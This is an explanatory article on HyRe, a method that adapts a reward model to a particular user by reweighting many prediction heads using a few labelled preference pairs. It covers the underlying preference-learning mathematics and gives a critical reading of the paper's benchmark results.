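# HyRe: adapting a reward model to a user by reweighting its prediction heads

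## Why one reward model does not fit every user

HyRe, short for Hypothesis Reweighting, is a method for adapting a reward model to a particular user or task with a handful of labelled examples. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. Most developers train one reward model on the pooled judgments of many people, so it scores responses the same way for every user. HyRe trains one network with many small output modules, called heads, each of which gives its own score. It then uses a few comparisons from the user to decide how much weight each head gets.

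Yoonho Lee and six coauthors at Stanford posted the first version of the HyRe paper on the preprint server arXiv in December 2024 as *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. They presented it at a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. ("Test time" and "inference time" both refer to the stage at which a trained model is in use.) Lee, Williams and colleagues (2026) published the full paper under the new title in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the revised arXiv text dates from April 2026. The emphasis also changed between versions. The 2024 version tested reward models with 2 billion parameters, and much of it covered adaptation in general, including tests on regression problems and medical images. The workshop version added a model with 8 billion parameters, and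 the 2026 text opens with personalization.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label that records which of them an annotator preferred. To turn a pile of such pairs into a scoring function, developers usually start from a language model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, they attach a small linear layer that converts the model's final internal representation of the text into a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices:

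$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the annotator picks the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. Only gaps matter, so adding a constant to every score does not change the probabilities. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded choices by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Zermelo used the same probability formula for chess in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*.

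In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model stands in for the annotators. The language model $\pi$ writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts $\pi$ toward responses that score well:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The last term penalizes distance from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, because a model trained only to raise the score tends to exploit the score's flaws. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe others followed, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Later recipes have many more stages, and some of them reward answers that a program can check. Preference-trained reward models are still used, for example in the last stage of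 DeepSeek's R1 recipe, which combines them with checkable problems.

### What the pooled score leaves out

Preference labels are judgments. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and some may favor a longer response because it looks more helpful. Suppose, then, that 60% of annotators always prefer the shorter of two answers and 40% always prefer the longer one, and that the developer pools their labels without names. Let $d$ be the score of the short answer minus the score of the long one. The average loss is

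$$-0.6\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\log\sigma(-d)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(d) - 0.6$, so the minimum lies where $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, at $d = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. The trained model predicts a 60% chance that the short answer wins. This is the correct probability for a randomly drawn annotator, and more data of the same kind won't change it, but nobody in the example prefers short answers 60% of the time.

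The 40% who like long answers get the wrong ranking on every such pair. The other 60% get the right ranking, but only by a small margin. A long response needs only 0.41 points from some other quality, such as a friendlier tone, to overtake a short one, and these users would never make that trade.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences the label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instructions the annotator received. A public dataset from Anthropic contains some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and a model trained on the mixture has no input that distinguishes them. Siththaranjan et al. prove that Bradley-Terry training, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, ranks responses by their Borda count, which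 is the average probability that a response beats each of the alternatives.

Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most feedback is against including information on the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Win rates don't measure how much each user gains or loses. With invented numbers, suppose a paragraph on the grant makes a response 1 unit less useful to 80% of users and 10 units more useful to the other 20%. Including it raises average usefulness by 1.2 units, but the response that includes it loses four comparisons in five.

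### One erratic judge or many steady ones

A 60% label rate can have more than one cause, and HyRe starts from that ambiguity. There is an equivalent way to write Bradley-Terry, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to papers from 1965 and 1967. Give each response a score plus a random term, and let the judge pick response $i$ over response $j$ whenever

$$r_i + \varepsilon_i > r_j + \varepsilon_j$$

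The terms $\varepsilon$ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative probability is $\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})$. Fix $\varepsilon_i$, take the chance that $\varepsilon_j$ is small enough for $i$ to win, then average over $\varepsilon_i$ with the substitution $t = e^{-\varepsilon_i}$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \int_0^\infty e^{-t}\, e^{-t\,e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}\, dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

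This is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The calculation does not specify when the random terms are drawn. In games, it is natural to assume a new draw each time; *Ludometrics* (2018), a study of luck in games, treats the totals as performances that vary around a player's skill. Applied to annotation, this describes a single judge who might answer differently tomorrow. But we can equally well draw the terms once per judge and keep them fixed. Each judge then has a fixed ranking, and the 60% is the share of judges who prefer one option.

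Lee, Williams and colleagues motivate HyRe by interpreting preference data as coming from many judges, each with clear, consistent preferences. If pooled data do mix such points of view, and a model could recover them, a few answers from a new user would show which one fits. The researchers do not claim that HyRe's heads approximate Gumbel variables.

That restraint is sensible, because the literal version would make personalization close to hopeless. If the terms were independent, a judge's bias on one prompt would carry no information about the same judge's bias on another, and five labels would not help predict a sixth. HyRe works only if tastes persist from prompt to prompt, as a liking for short answers does. Even when judges are consistent, a population of them may not produce Bradley-Terry probabilities. For example, if three equal groups rank responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two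 thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, lists such cycles among the known violations of the Bradley-Terry model.

Could the labels themselves reveal which story is true? Not if they are anonymous and annotators have to choose a side, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* Applied to the example, their theorem leaves at least three possibilities:

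| What the annotators are like | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers and picks the short answer 6 times in 10 | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always pick short, 40% always pick long | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always pick short, 80% have no preference and flip a coin | 48% | 40% |

All of them yield 60% for the short answer. Asking the same person twice distinguishes them, because the gap between the two disagreement rates measures how much of the disagreement lasts. An option to abstain would identify the people who choose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a related result by Qin and colleagues, who show that identifying the distribution of annotator types requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices.

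This hurts HyRe less than it might seem, because the method does not have to estimate how many people like short answers. It only needs to have a suitable scoring function available for a user who does. The user's own labels also provide several judgments from one known source, which the anonymous pool lacks. However, the theorems show that heads trained on anonymous pairs need not correspond to real groups of annotators.

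### Underspecification

The HyRe paper treats personalization as a special case of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can still behave differently in deployment. The researchers found such differences in image recognition, medical imaging and language processing, and changing the random seed was sometimes enough to produce them. Underspecification is different from having training data that favor a wrong rule, which would give every well-trained model the same defect.

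The right scoring function for a reward model can be uncertain for several reasons, which need different remedies. People may disagree, as in the 60/40 example, in which case more pooled labels will not separate the groups. Or there may be too little data. With only a few training pairs on tax questions, many scoring functions fit them all but score the next pair differently, and collecting more pairs would resolve the uncertainty. A third reason is a shift in the kind of input. If the longer answer in every training pair was also the more accurate one, a function that scores length and a function that scores accuracy fit equally well. Adding more such pairs would not distinguish the two functions, but a long answer that is wrong would.

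The idea of learning several functions first and choosing between them later comes from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which shares two authors with HyRe. The paper describes a set of training photographs in which cows stand on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background both score perfectly on these photographs, but they can be told apart with one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert.

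Their method, DivDis, trains a network with several heads to be accurate on the labelled data, while penalizing statistical dependence between the heads' predictions on unlabelled data from the new setting. It then requests labels for the cases on which the heads disagree most and keeps the most accurate head. On tasks where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly during training, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting beat two fine-tuning methods that had 128. HyRe follows the same two steps, but it uses frozen random networks instead of a penalty to make the heads differ, and it uses the labels to weight all the heads instead of picking one.

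### The proposal and its weak point

HyRe trains one reward model with many heads, usually a hundred, on pooled preference data that doesn't record who gave which label. For each new user or task, someone supplies a few labelled pairs, and five can be enough for a measurable gain. HyRe scores those pairs with every head, gives more weight to the heads that predicted the labels well, and uses the weighted combination as the reward model for that user or task, without retraining. This should work if the pooled data are consistent with several meanings of "better", the heads capture those meanings, and a few labels are enough to identify the right one.

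Aggregate data very likely leave several readings open, but the premise about the heads is much less certain. All heads minimize the same loss on the same pool, and in the 60/40 example that loss pulls each of them toward 60%. A head that gave the short answer a 99% chance would fit the larger group very well, but its average loss on the pooled labels would be 1.85, against 0.67 for a head that predicts 60%. Plentiful, evenly mixed labels therefore discourage the sharp, one-sided heads that the steady-judges reading requires. Heads can differ only where training does not force them to agree, because the relevant pairs are sparse, the new inputs are unfamiliar, or training stops before the heads converge. Whether those differences can capture the tastes of actual users is an empirical question.

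Whether a few labels are enough depends on whether some head, or weighted mix of heads, comes close to what the user wants. If one head favors short answers and another favors long ones, one comparison between a short and a long answer is enough to choose between them. If no head or mix comes close, more labels can only help find the least bad combination.

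## How HyRe trains its heads and reweights them

HyRe uses gradient descent only during training, which happens once. Adapting to a new user or task changes only a list of weights, one number per head.

### One backbone, a hundred heads

The researchers start from a language model that already works as a reward model and use it as the backbone. It turns a prompt and a response into one long vector, $z$, and everything HyRe adds takes this vector as input. In the design that *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* uses for preferences, the shared-base ensemble, the score of head $k$ is a sum:

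$$f_k(z) = f_k^{\theta}(z) + f_k^{p}(z)$$

The part $f_k^{\theta}$ is trainable. The part $f_k^{p}$ is the prior network, which starts with random parameters and keeps them throughout training.

The frozen part of each head keeps the heads different on unfamiliar kinds of pairs. Suppose the loss pulls the score gap toward 1 on a training pair, and the frozen parts of heads A and B contribute gaps of 3 and −2. Gradient descent then moves the trainable parts toward −2 and 3, so both heads end up near 1. On an unfamiliar kind of pair, the trainable parts have not been trained to cancel the frozen parts. If the frozen parts contribute 2 and −4 there, and the trainable parts contribute nothing, head A ranks the first response higher and head B ranks the second higher. The researchers argue that without prior networks, the heads would adapt to one another during training and end up similar. A multiplier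 called the prior scale, which is 100 in all the main preference experiments, sets the size of the frozen part.

Training minimizes the plain sum of the heads' losses, $\sum_k \mathcal{L}(f_k, \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$, where each term is a Bradley-Terry loss. It runs for 5,000 steps of 16 pairs each, for a total of 80,000 pairs from a training set of more than 300,000. This short run may help preserve differences between the heads that longer training would remove.

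A hundred heads add 550,000 parameters to a backbone of 2 billion, or 0.03%, and less than 1% to time and memory. The overhead is this small only because the heads share most of their parameters. The trainable network and the prior network each have one hidden layer of 128 units. If every head had its own pair of hidden layers, the heads would add around 50 million parameters. The reported 550,000 matches two networks with 100 outputs each that take a vector of 2,048 numbers as input, the width of the original Gemma 2B model. Each head is therefore a different weighted sum of the same 128 learned features and the same 128 random ones, so the heads are less independent than one might expect of an ensemble.

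The paper also tests an epinet, a small network that takes the backbone's features and a random vector, called the index, as input. Each draw of the index gives a different scoring function, so a hundred draws make an ensemble with a hundred members.

Early on, the researchers tried to get varied heads by explicitly penalizing similarity, as DivDis does. They found that such penalties could overpower the training signal and leave the heads diverse but inaccurate, though they give no figures for these trials. The DivDis penalty also needs unlabelled data from the new setting, and a developer does not know in advance who the users will be.

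Random priors don't guarantee that the heads will differ, however. The summed loss has no term for how much they differ, and the researchers acknowledge that the heads may collapse to the same function, in which case reweighting does nothing. This did not happen in their preference experiments. Across 21 subsets of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the best head was on average 73 percentage points more accurate than the worst. On one subset, about refusing offensive requests, the best head ranked every pair correctly and the worst ranked none correctly.

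These gaps are too large to reflect taste alone. On the six coding subsets, where correctness decides which response is better, the best head scored 77 to 88 points higher than the worst, so the worst head was right on fewer than a quarter of the pairs. Some of HyRe's gain may therefore come from discarding poor heads, which would help any user, and some from matching a particular user's preferences.

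### From labels to weights

Adaptation goes as follows:

1. Give each of the $K$ heads the weight $1/K$.
2. Take a pair from the target distribution and obtain the user's label.
3. Score both responses with every head. Add 1 to the error count $L_k$ of each head that ranks the pair wrongly.
4. Set each weight to $w_k = e^{-L_k} / \sum_j e^{-L_j}$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the labels run out, then score new responses with $f_w = \sum_k w_k f_k$.

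The costly part is running the backbone, and a single pass over the labelled responses serves all the heads. Each error multiplies a head's weight, relative to the others, by $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. With four heads and five labelled pairs, the result might be:

| Errors on five pairs | $e^{-L_k}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

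Even one label can noticeably change the weights. If 60 of 100 equally weighted heads rank the pair correctly, their combined share of the weight rises from 60% to $60/(60 + 40 \times 0.37)$, or about 80%.

Telling good heads from slightly better ones takes more labels. After five labels, a head that is 10 percentage points more accurate than another will have made half an error fewer, on average, which gives it 1.6 times the weight. After 20 labels, it will have made two fewer errors on average, which gives it 7.4 times the weight. Luck also matters when there are only five labels. Among 100 heads that guessed at random, about three would get all five pairs right.

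HyRe usually spreads weight across many heads. The effective number of heads, $\exp(-\sum_k w_k \ln w_k)$, is 100 when all weights are equal and 1 when one head has all the weight. After 20 labels it averaged 43, ranging from 21.5 on a subset of adversarial instructions, where the heads disagreed more, to 76 on one coding subset.

HyRe sets each head's weight from its error count, which ignores how large the head's scores are, and then multiplies the head's scores by that weight. A head with little weight can therefore decide the result if its scores are large enough. In the four-head example, suppose the two best heads each favor response A over response B by 0.5 points, the head with three errors favors B by 20, and the last head is neutral. The total is $0.96 \times 0.5 - 0.035 \times 20 \approx -0.2$, so B wins even though the only head favoring it has 3.5% of the weight.

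The weights also cannot be negative. A head that ranks nearly every pair wrongly would be informative with its sign flipped, but HyRe can only push its weight toward zero. If all heads rank a pair wrongly, every weighting of them does too. The researchers argue that the restriction is a reasonable tradeoff when labels are few, because a more flexible fit would overfit the noise in them.

### Loss, temperature and the choice of pairs

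Counting errors discards information, because it treats a narrow mistake the same as a confident one. The natural alternative is cross-entropy, the $-\log\sigma$ loss used in training. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* compares the two on three parts of RewardBench. On DoNotAnswer, which tests whether a model declines requests it should decline, accuracy before adaptation was 58.6%. With ten labels, it rose to 71.3% using error counts and 62.3% using cross-entropy. On the other two parts, ten labels also gave higher accuracy with error counts than with cross-entropy, by 2 to 3 points.

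With one label, cross-entropy was slightly ahead on DoNotAnswer, 62.5% against 60.8%, but the next nine labels added nothing. The researchers attribute this to cross-entropy having no upper limit. If a head scores the wrong response 20 points higher, its loss is about 20 and its weight shrinks by a factor of 500 million. One mislabelled or unusual pair can therefore permanently eliminate a good head, whereas with an error count it can only cut the head's weight to 0.37 of its previous value. This fits the flat results after the first label. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing limit, because the scale of the loss also matters. Dividing cross-entropy by 10 would also have made the reweighting gentler, and the paper does not report such a test.

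That scale is what the temperature $\tau$ controls, in the more general rule $w_k \propto e^{-L_k/\tau}$. HyRe sets it to 1. The researchers varied it and averaged accuracy over 10 subsets of RewardBench:

| Temperature | An error multiplies the weight by | Accuracy, 1 label | Accuracy, 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 92.7% | 93.7% |
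| 2 | 0.61 | 92.6% | 93.5% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 92.4% | 92.9% |

At 0.01, only the heads tied for the fewest errors keep any weight, and 19 more labels barely help. At 10, the weights stay close to equal. The margins of error are about 0.3 points, so the data rule out the extremes but do not distinguish well between 0.5, 1 and 2.

A developer can also choose which pairs the user labels. One criterion, entropy, selects the pair on which the weighted ensemble's prediction is closest to 50%. Another, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual heads from the ensemble's uncertainty, so it favors pairs on which the heads make confident but conflicting predictions. If every head gives a pair 50%, entropy is at its maximum and BALD is zero. In the test, entropy scored highest at 40 labels, with 89.8% against 89.0% for BALD and 88.8% for random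 choice. BALD should have done better, since a label may not settle a pair that every head puts at 50%. With a single label, random choice was best by a point. The unadapted ensemble scored 84.4%, so these differences are small compared with the gain from having labels at all.

### Is it the only coherent update?

The researchers present the exponential rule as more than a heuristic. They call HyRe "the unique coherent way to update ensemble weights from a loss function", and they rest this on a theorem by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the data, so it needs a model of how the data arise. Generalized Bayesian inference replaces that probability with $e^{-\text{loss}}$, for a loss of the analyst's choosing. The theorem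 derives this form from five conditions, which for HyRe's heads amount to the following:

- Updating on one label and then another gives the same weights as updating on both at once.
- Dropping some heads before the update gives the same result as dropping them afterwards.
- A larger loss leads to a smaller weight.
- If all heads have the same loss, the weights stay as they were.
- Adding the same constant to every head's loss makes no difference.

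The proof is short if one works with ratios of weights, as *A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information* does. Let $t$ be the ratio of head 1's weight to head 2's, and $d$ the loss of head 1 minus the loss of head 2. Since other heads and added constants are irrelevant, the new ratio is some function $\phi(d,t)$. Now bring in a head 3 with the same loss as head 2, and let $s$ be the ratio of head 2's weight to head 3's, which the update leaves alone. The new ratio of head 1 to head 3 is then $s\,\phi(d,t)$. It is also $\phi(d, ts)$, because head 1 differs from head 3 by the same $d$. The two expressions can agree for all $s$ and $t$ only if $\phi(d,t) = t\,g(d)$ for some function $g$. Updating in two steps or one then requires

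$$g(d + e) = g(d)\,g(e)$$

and the only decreasing solutions are $g(d) = e^{-\eta d}$, with $\eta$ any positive number.

So the conditions determine the exponential form but not $\eta$, which is $1/\tau$, the inverse of the temperature. Bissiri and colleagues treat the scale of the loss as a separate problem and describe several ways to set it, without endorsing any in particular. One of their methods matches the expected loss from the data to the expected loss from the prior. They advise against it when the prior is flat, as HyRe's is. It would give $\eta = 0$, and the labels would have no effect.

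The theorem also leaves the choice of loss open. Cross-entropy satisfies all five conditions, and so does a temperature of 0.01. The uniqueness result therefore holds only for a given loss and scale. The experiments show that these choices affect accuracy, and the case for using error counts at temperature 1 is empirical.

The temperature can be read as an assumption about how often the user's labels agree with the right head. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that a loss-based update is an ordinary Bayesian one only if the loss is a negative log-probability, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Their test adds up $e^{-\eta \cdot \text{loss}}$ over all possible observations, where $\eta$ is 1 divided by the temperature, and checks that the total is the same for every hypothesis. HyRe passes this test when the loss counts errors,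 because each pair has one possible label that agrees with the head and one that does not, so the total is $1 + e^{-\eta}$ for every head. Its update is therefore ordinary Bayes under the assumption that one head is right and that the user's labels agree with it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. This probability is practically 100% at temperature 0.01, 73% at 1, and 52% at 10.

Cross-entropy at temperature 1 is also ordinary Bayes, but it treats each head's confidence as accurate. The test on DoNotAnswer can be read as evidence that these confidences predict a new user's labels poorly, and that a flat 73% is safer. That figure is somewhat cautious. If the right head agreed with the user on 92% of pairs, the matching temperature would be about 0.41.

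### The best head and the best mix

Online learning, the study of predictions made one at a time with feedback after each, has the same rule under another name. In the Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, a learner has $K$ experts to follow and multiplies each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \cdot \text{loss}}$ after every round. If the learner picks an expert at random according to the weights, its expected number of mistakes over $N$ rounds exceeds that of the best expert by at most

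$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta N}{8}$$

This bound holds for any sequence of labels, including labels for pairs that the algorithm selected. For 100 heads, 20 labels and $\eta = 1$, it is about 7 extra mistakes, which is too loose to explain HyRe's results. It also covers only mistakes made while the labels come in, whereas HyRe is meant to rank later, unlabelled pairs.

Hedge's benchmark is the best single expert, and HyRe's weight likewise converges to the head with the lowest error rate as labels accumulate. After $N$ labels, a head with error rate $\epsilon_k$ has made about $N\epsilon_k$ errors, so its weight relative to the best head is roughly $e^{-N(\epsilon_k - \epsilon_{\min})}$. For a head whose error rate is 5 percentage points higher than the best head's, this is 0.37 at 20 labels and 0.007 at 100.

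The best single head can be much less accurate than a mix of heads. Suppose three heads are wrong on 32%, 34% and 34% of pairs, no two are wrong on the same pair, and all score gaps are the same size. With equal weights, the two correct heads always outvote the wrong one, so the ensemble is right on 100% of pairs. But the first head gains weight as labels accumulate, and if each head makes errors at its average rate, the first has more than half the weight after about 35 labels. From then on, it alone determines the ensemble's choice, and accuracy falls to 68%. Chance differences in the error counts can make this happen much sooner.

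McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, trace this behavior to what Bayesian and generalized Bayesian updates minimize. In HyRe's terms, the weights are the solution to

$$\min_{q} \; \sum_k q_k L_k + \sum_k q_k \ln (K q_k)$$

over all sets of weights $q$ that sum to 1. The first term is the average of the heads' losses. The second is a penalty for moving away from equal weights, and it matters less and less as the losses grow. Nowhere does the formula contain the loss of the combined prediction, so it cannot register that two heads correct each other's mistakes. McLatchie and colleagues propose to minimize the loss of the combination instead, and show that this converges to the best mix. But their rule is generally not coherent in the sense of Bissiri and colleagues, because the old weights and the new label are not enough to compute the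 new weights. Coherence, which the HyRe paper counts in the method's favor, is thus part of what keeps it from aiming at the best mix.

How much accuracy HyRe loses by shifting weight toward a single head depends on the number of labels. For the newer of the two 2-billion-parameter models, *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* reports "oracle" scores on RewardBench, which use the test labels to find the best head and the best weights. The best head scored 91.8% and the best weights 93.1%. Part of that 1.3-point difference may be overfitting, since a hundred adjustable weights can fit the test labels more closely than a choice among a hundred heads. HyRe with ten labels scored 89.7%, below both. At that stage, a shortage of labels reduces accuracy more than the shift toward a single head does. About 43 heads are still active after 20 labels, so HyRe retains much of the benefit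 of averaging. The shift would become a problem for a user who supplied hundreds of labels.

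## What the authors' experiments found

For the main experiments, the researchers attached heads to public reward models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters and trained the heads on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They report accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, so guessing would give 50%. All the ratings in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, so this dataset doesn't fit the idea that pooled data mix many judges with steady tastes. The heads' differences must come from the prior networks and from whatever GPT-4's ratings leave undetermined.

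### What counts as a user

The 32 targets in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* come from four collections:

| Collection | What one target is | What the labels reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Elix | One of five levels of education, from elementary school to expert | How well answers written by GPT-4 suit a reader at that level |
| RewardBench | A task category, such as coding or declining unsafe requests | Which response is better at the task |
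| PERSONA | An invented person | What that person would supposedly prefer |
| Anthropic HH | Helpfulness or harmlessness | Judgments of many human annotators, pooled |

None of these targets is a real individual. PERSONA comes closest, with a thousand invented people and 200 preference pairs for each. The researchers sampled ten of these people, including a Navy weapons specialist who collects military memorabilia, a retired pediatrician who hums Scottish tunes, and a one-year-old boy from Missouri, whose preferences between chatbot answers can only be guessed.

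Invented users are probably easier to adapt to than real ones, because a persona's labels all follow from one written profile. Real people get tired, change their minds and care about things that no profile mentions, and if a user gives only five labels, one careless answer makes up a fifth of the evidence.

### RewardBench with one to ten labels

The researchers claim that five labelled pairs per target are enough for HyRe to beat the best reward models of both sizes on RewardBench. The 2024 text is bolder and speaks of one to five. These are the overall scores, in percent:

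| Reward model | Base model | Uniform ensemble | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older 2B (GRM-Gemma-2B) | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| Newer 2B (GRM-Gemma2-2B) | 88.4 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 89.7 |
| 8B | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.0 |

The base model is the public reward model before the researchers added any heads. For the newer 2B model, the strongest existing model at that size, adding heads lowered the score by 1.3 points, and the first label lowered it by another 0.6. Five labels brought the score to 0.1 points above the base, which is too little to mean much, and ten labels gave a gain of 1.3 points. The 8B results are steadier. The first label already helped, and ten labels removed a sixth of the errors.

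Even the gain of 0.1 points depends on how one averages. The 2024 version splits the 2B scores into RewardBench's four categories. For the base models and their rivals, the overall score is the plain average of the four. For the uniform ensemble and HyRe, the reported overall score is 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than that average. The researchers may have weighted the subsets differently, but the two kinds of total are then not comparable. The last row of this table applies the plain average to the newer 2B model throughout:

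| Category | Base model | Uniform ensemble | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.0 | 96.4 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 96.4 |
| Chat Hard | 77.2 | 73.1 | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.4 | 85.1 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| Reasoning | 91.2 | 89.8 | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.5 |
| Plain average | 88.4 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 87.7 | 89.3 |

On this basis, five labels leave the model 0.7 points below its base, and ten labels put it 0.9 points above.

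Results also differed by category. In Safety, adding the heads lowered the score, and ten labels did little more than recover the loss. In Chat, the uniform ensemble already beat the base model before any labels, and ten labels only brought the score back to that level. Reasoning is the clearest success, with scores above both the base model and the uniform ensemble from the first label on.

On Chat Hard, which contains trick questions and adversarial instructions, HyRe still scored below the base model with ten labels, and the same happened with the older 2B model. An oracle that picks the best head reaches 83.4% in this category, so the cause is probably not a lack of good heads, but ten labels were not enough to find them.

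The comparison with rival models needs even more care, because HyRe received labels from every subset and set its weights separately for each, while each rival was a single fixed model that received no labels. The researchers count 27 subsets, so "five labels" means five per subset, or 135 in total, and 27 differently weighted models. The rivals also dated from 2024. The August version of GPT-4 scored 86.7%, and the June version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 84.2%. The newer 2B model had beaten both before HyRe was applied. With ten labels per subset, the older one passed GPT-4 on the reported total but not on the plain average, which was 86.3%.

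A score of 95% leaves little room for improvement on the original RewardBench, but there is much more room on tests of individual taste. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where the correct choice depends on what a particular user has said they need, the best reward models reach only 70% to 75%. A model that is given the user's criteria gets 98% to 99%, so the labels are predictable from those criteria.

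On the same benchmark, the reward models scored well above 50% without any information about the user, because personal criteria overlap with general ones such as clear structure and constructive framing. Reweighting could therefore raise accuracy on a persona by favoring heads that are better at judging quality in general. One could test for this by adapting the weights to one persona and measuring their accuracy on another. If the accuracy held up, little of the gain would come from adapting to the user.

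### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The experiment on Anthropic's data comes close to such a test. People supplied the labels, the two targets conflict, and the researchers measured each adapted model on both:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.0% | 52.2% |
| Uniform ensemble | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| HyRe, adapted to helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| HyRe, adapted to harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |
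| Fine-tuned on helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuned on harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |

The two goals conflict strongly. A model fine-tuned on one scores about 32% on the other, far worse than guessing, because it tends to pick the response that annotators for the other goal rejected.

HyRe improved on the uniform ensemble for both targets, closing about 30% of the gap to the fine-tuned model in each case. It needed no retraining, while each fine-tuned model learned from the full training set for its goal. Compared with the base model, HyRe gained only 0.4 points on helpfulness. It gained 5.5 points on harmlessness, where the base model was barely better than chance.

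Adapting to helpfulness labels left harmlessness 0.3 points higher than in the uniform ensemble, but adapting to harmlessness labels lowered helpfulness from 66.3% to 64.2%. The second result contradicts the researchers' statement that adaptation to one goal retains or slightly improves performance on the other. Some loss is expected if the weights really follow the labels, since no scoring function can fully satisfy both goals. The drop is therefore better evidence of adaptation to a particular preference than a gain on both targets would have been.

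The 2024 version swaps the names of the two adapted models, which would mean that adapting to harmlessness labels improved helpfulness and vice versa. This looks like a mistake, because the accompanying text says adaptation improved performance on each target.

### The 20% figure

According to the 2026 abstract, HyRe "improves reward model accuracy by 20% across 32 personalization tasks", but in the 2024 text the same figure is for five personas. The other results fit only the five-persona claim.

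On RewardBench, the newer 2B model starts at 88.4%, so a perfect score would be a relative gain of only 13%. The actual gain with ten labels was 1.5%. On Anthropic's data, the relative gains over the base model were 0.6% for helpfulness and 11% for harmlessness. If the 32 targets are ten personas, the five Elix levels, the two Anthropic targets and 15 RewardBench subsets, the personas and Elix levels would have to improve by about 40% for the average gain to reach 20%, for example from 60% accuracy to 84%. With fewer personas and more RewardBench subsets, the required improvement would be larger.

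In the 2024 version, which averages over 18 targets from three collections, the uniform ensemble starts below the base model, but HyRe overtakes the base model within one to five labels in each collection. The gain depends heavily on the target. It is large for some personas but about a point on RewardBench, where the base model was already good.

### Averaging, reweighting and choosing responses

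How much of HyRe's accuracy comes from the labels, and how much from having a hundred heads? The 2024 version compares several ways of combining heads on RewardBench:

| Method | Labels per subset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0 | 59.0% |
| Weighting heads by their confidence | 0 | 68.3% |
| Majority vote | 0 | 83.7% |
| Convex optimization of the weights | 40 | 84.5% |
| HyRe | 1 | 83.9% |
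| HyRe | 5 | 85.7% |
| HyRe | 10 | 86.3% |
| HyRe | 40 | 87.7% |

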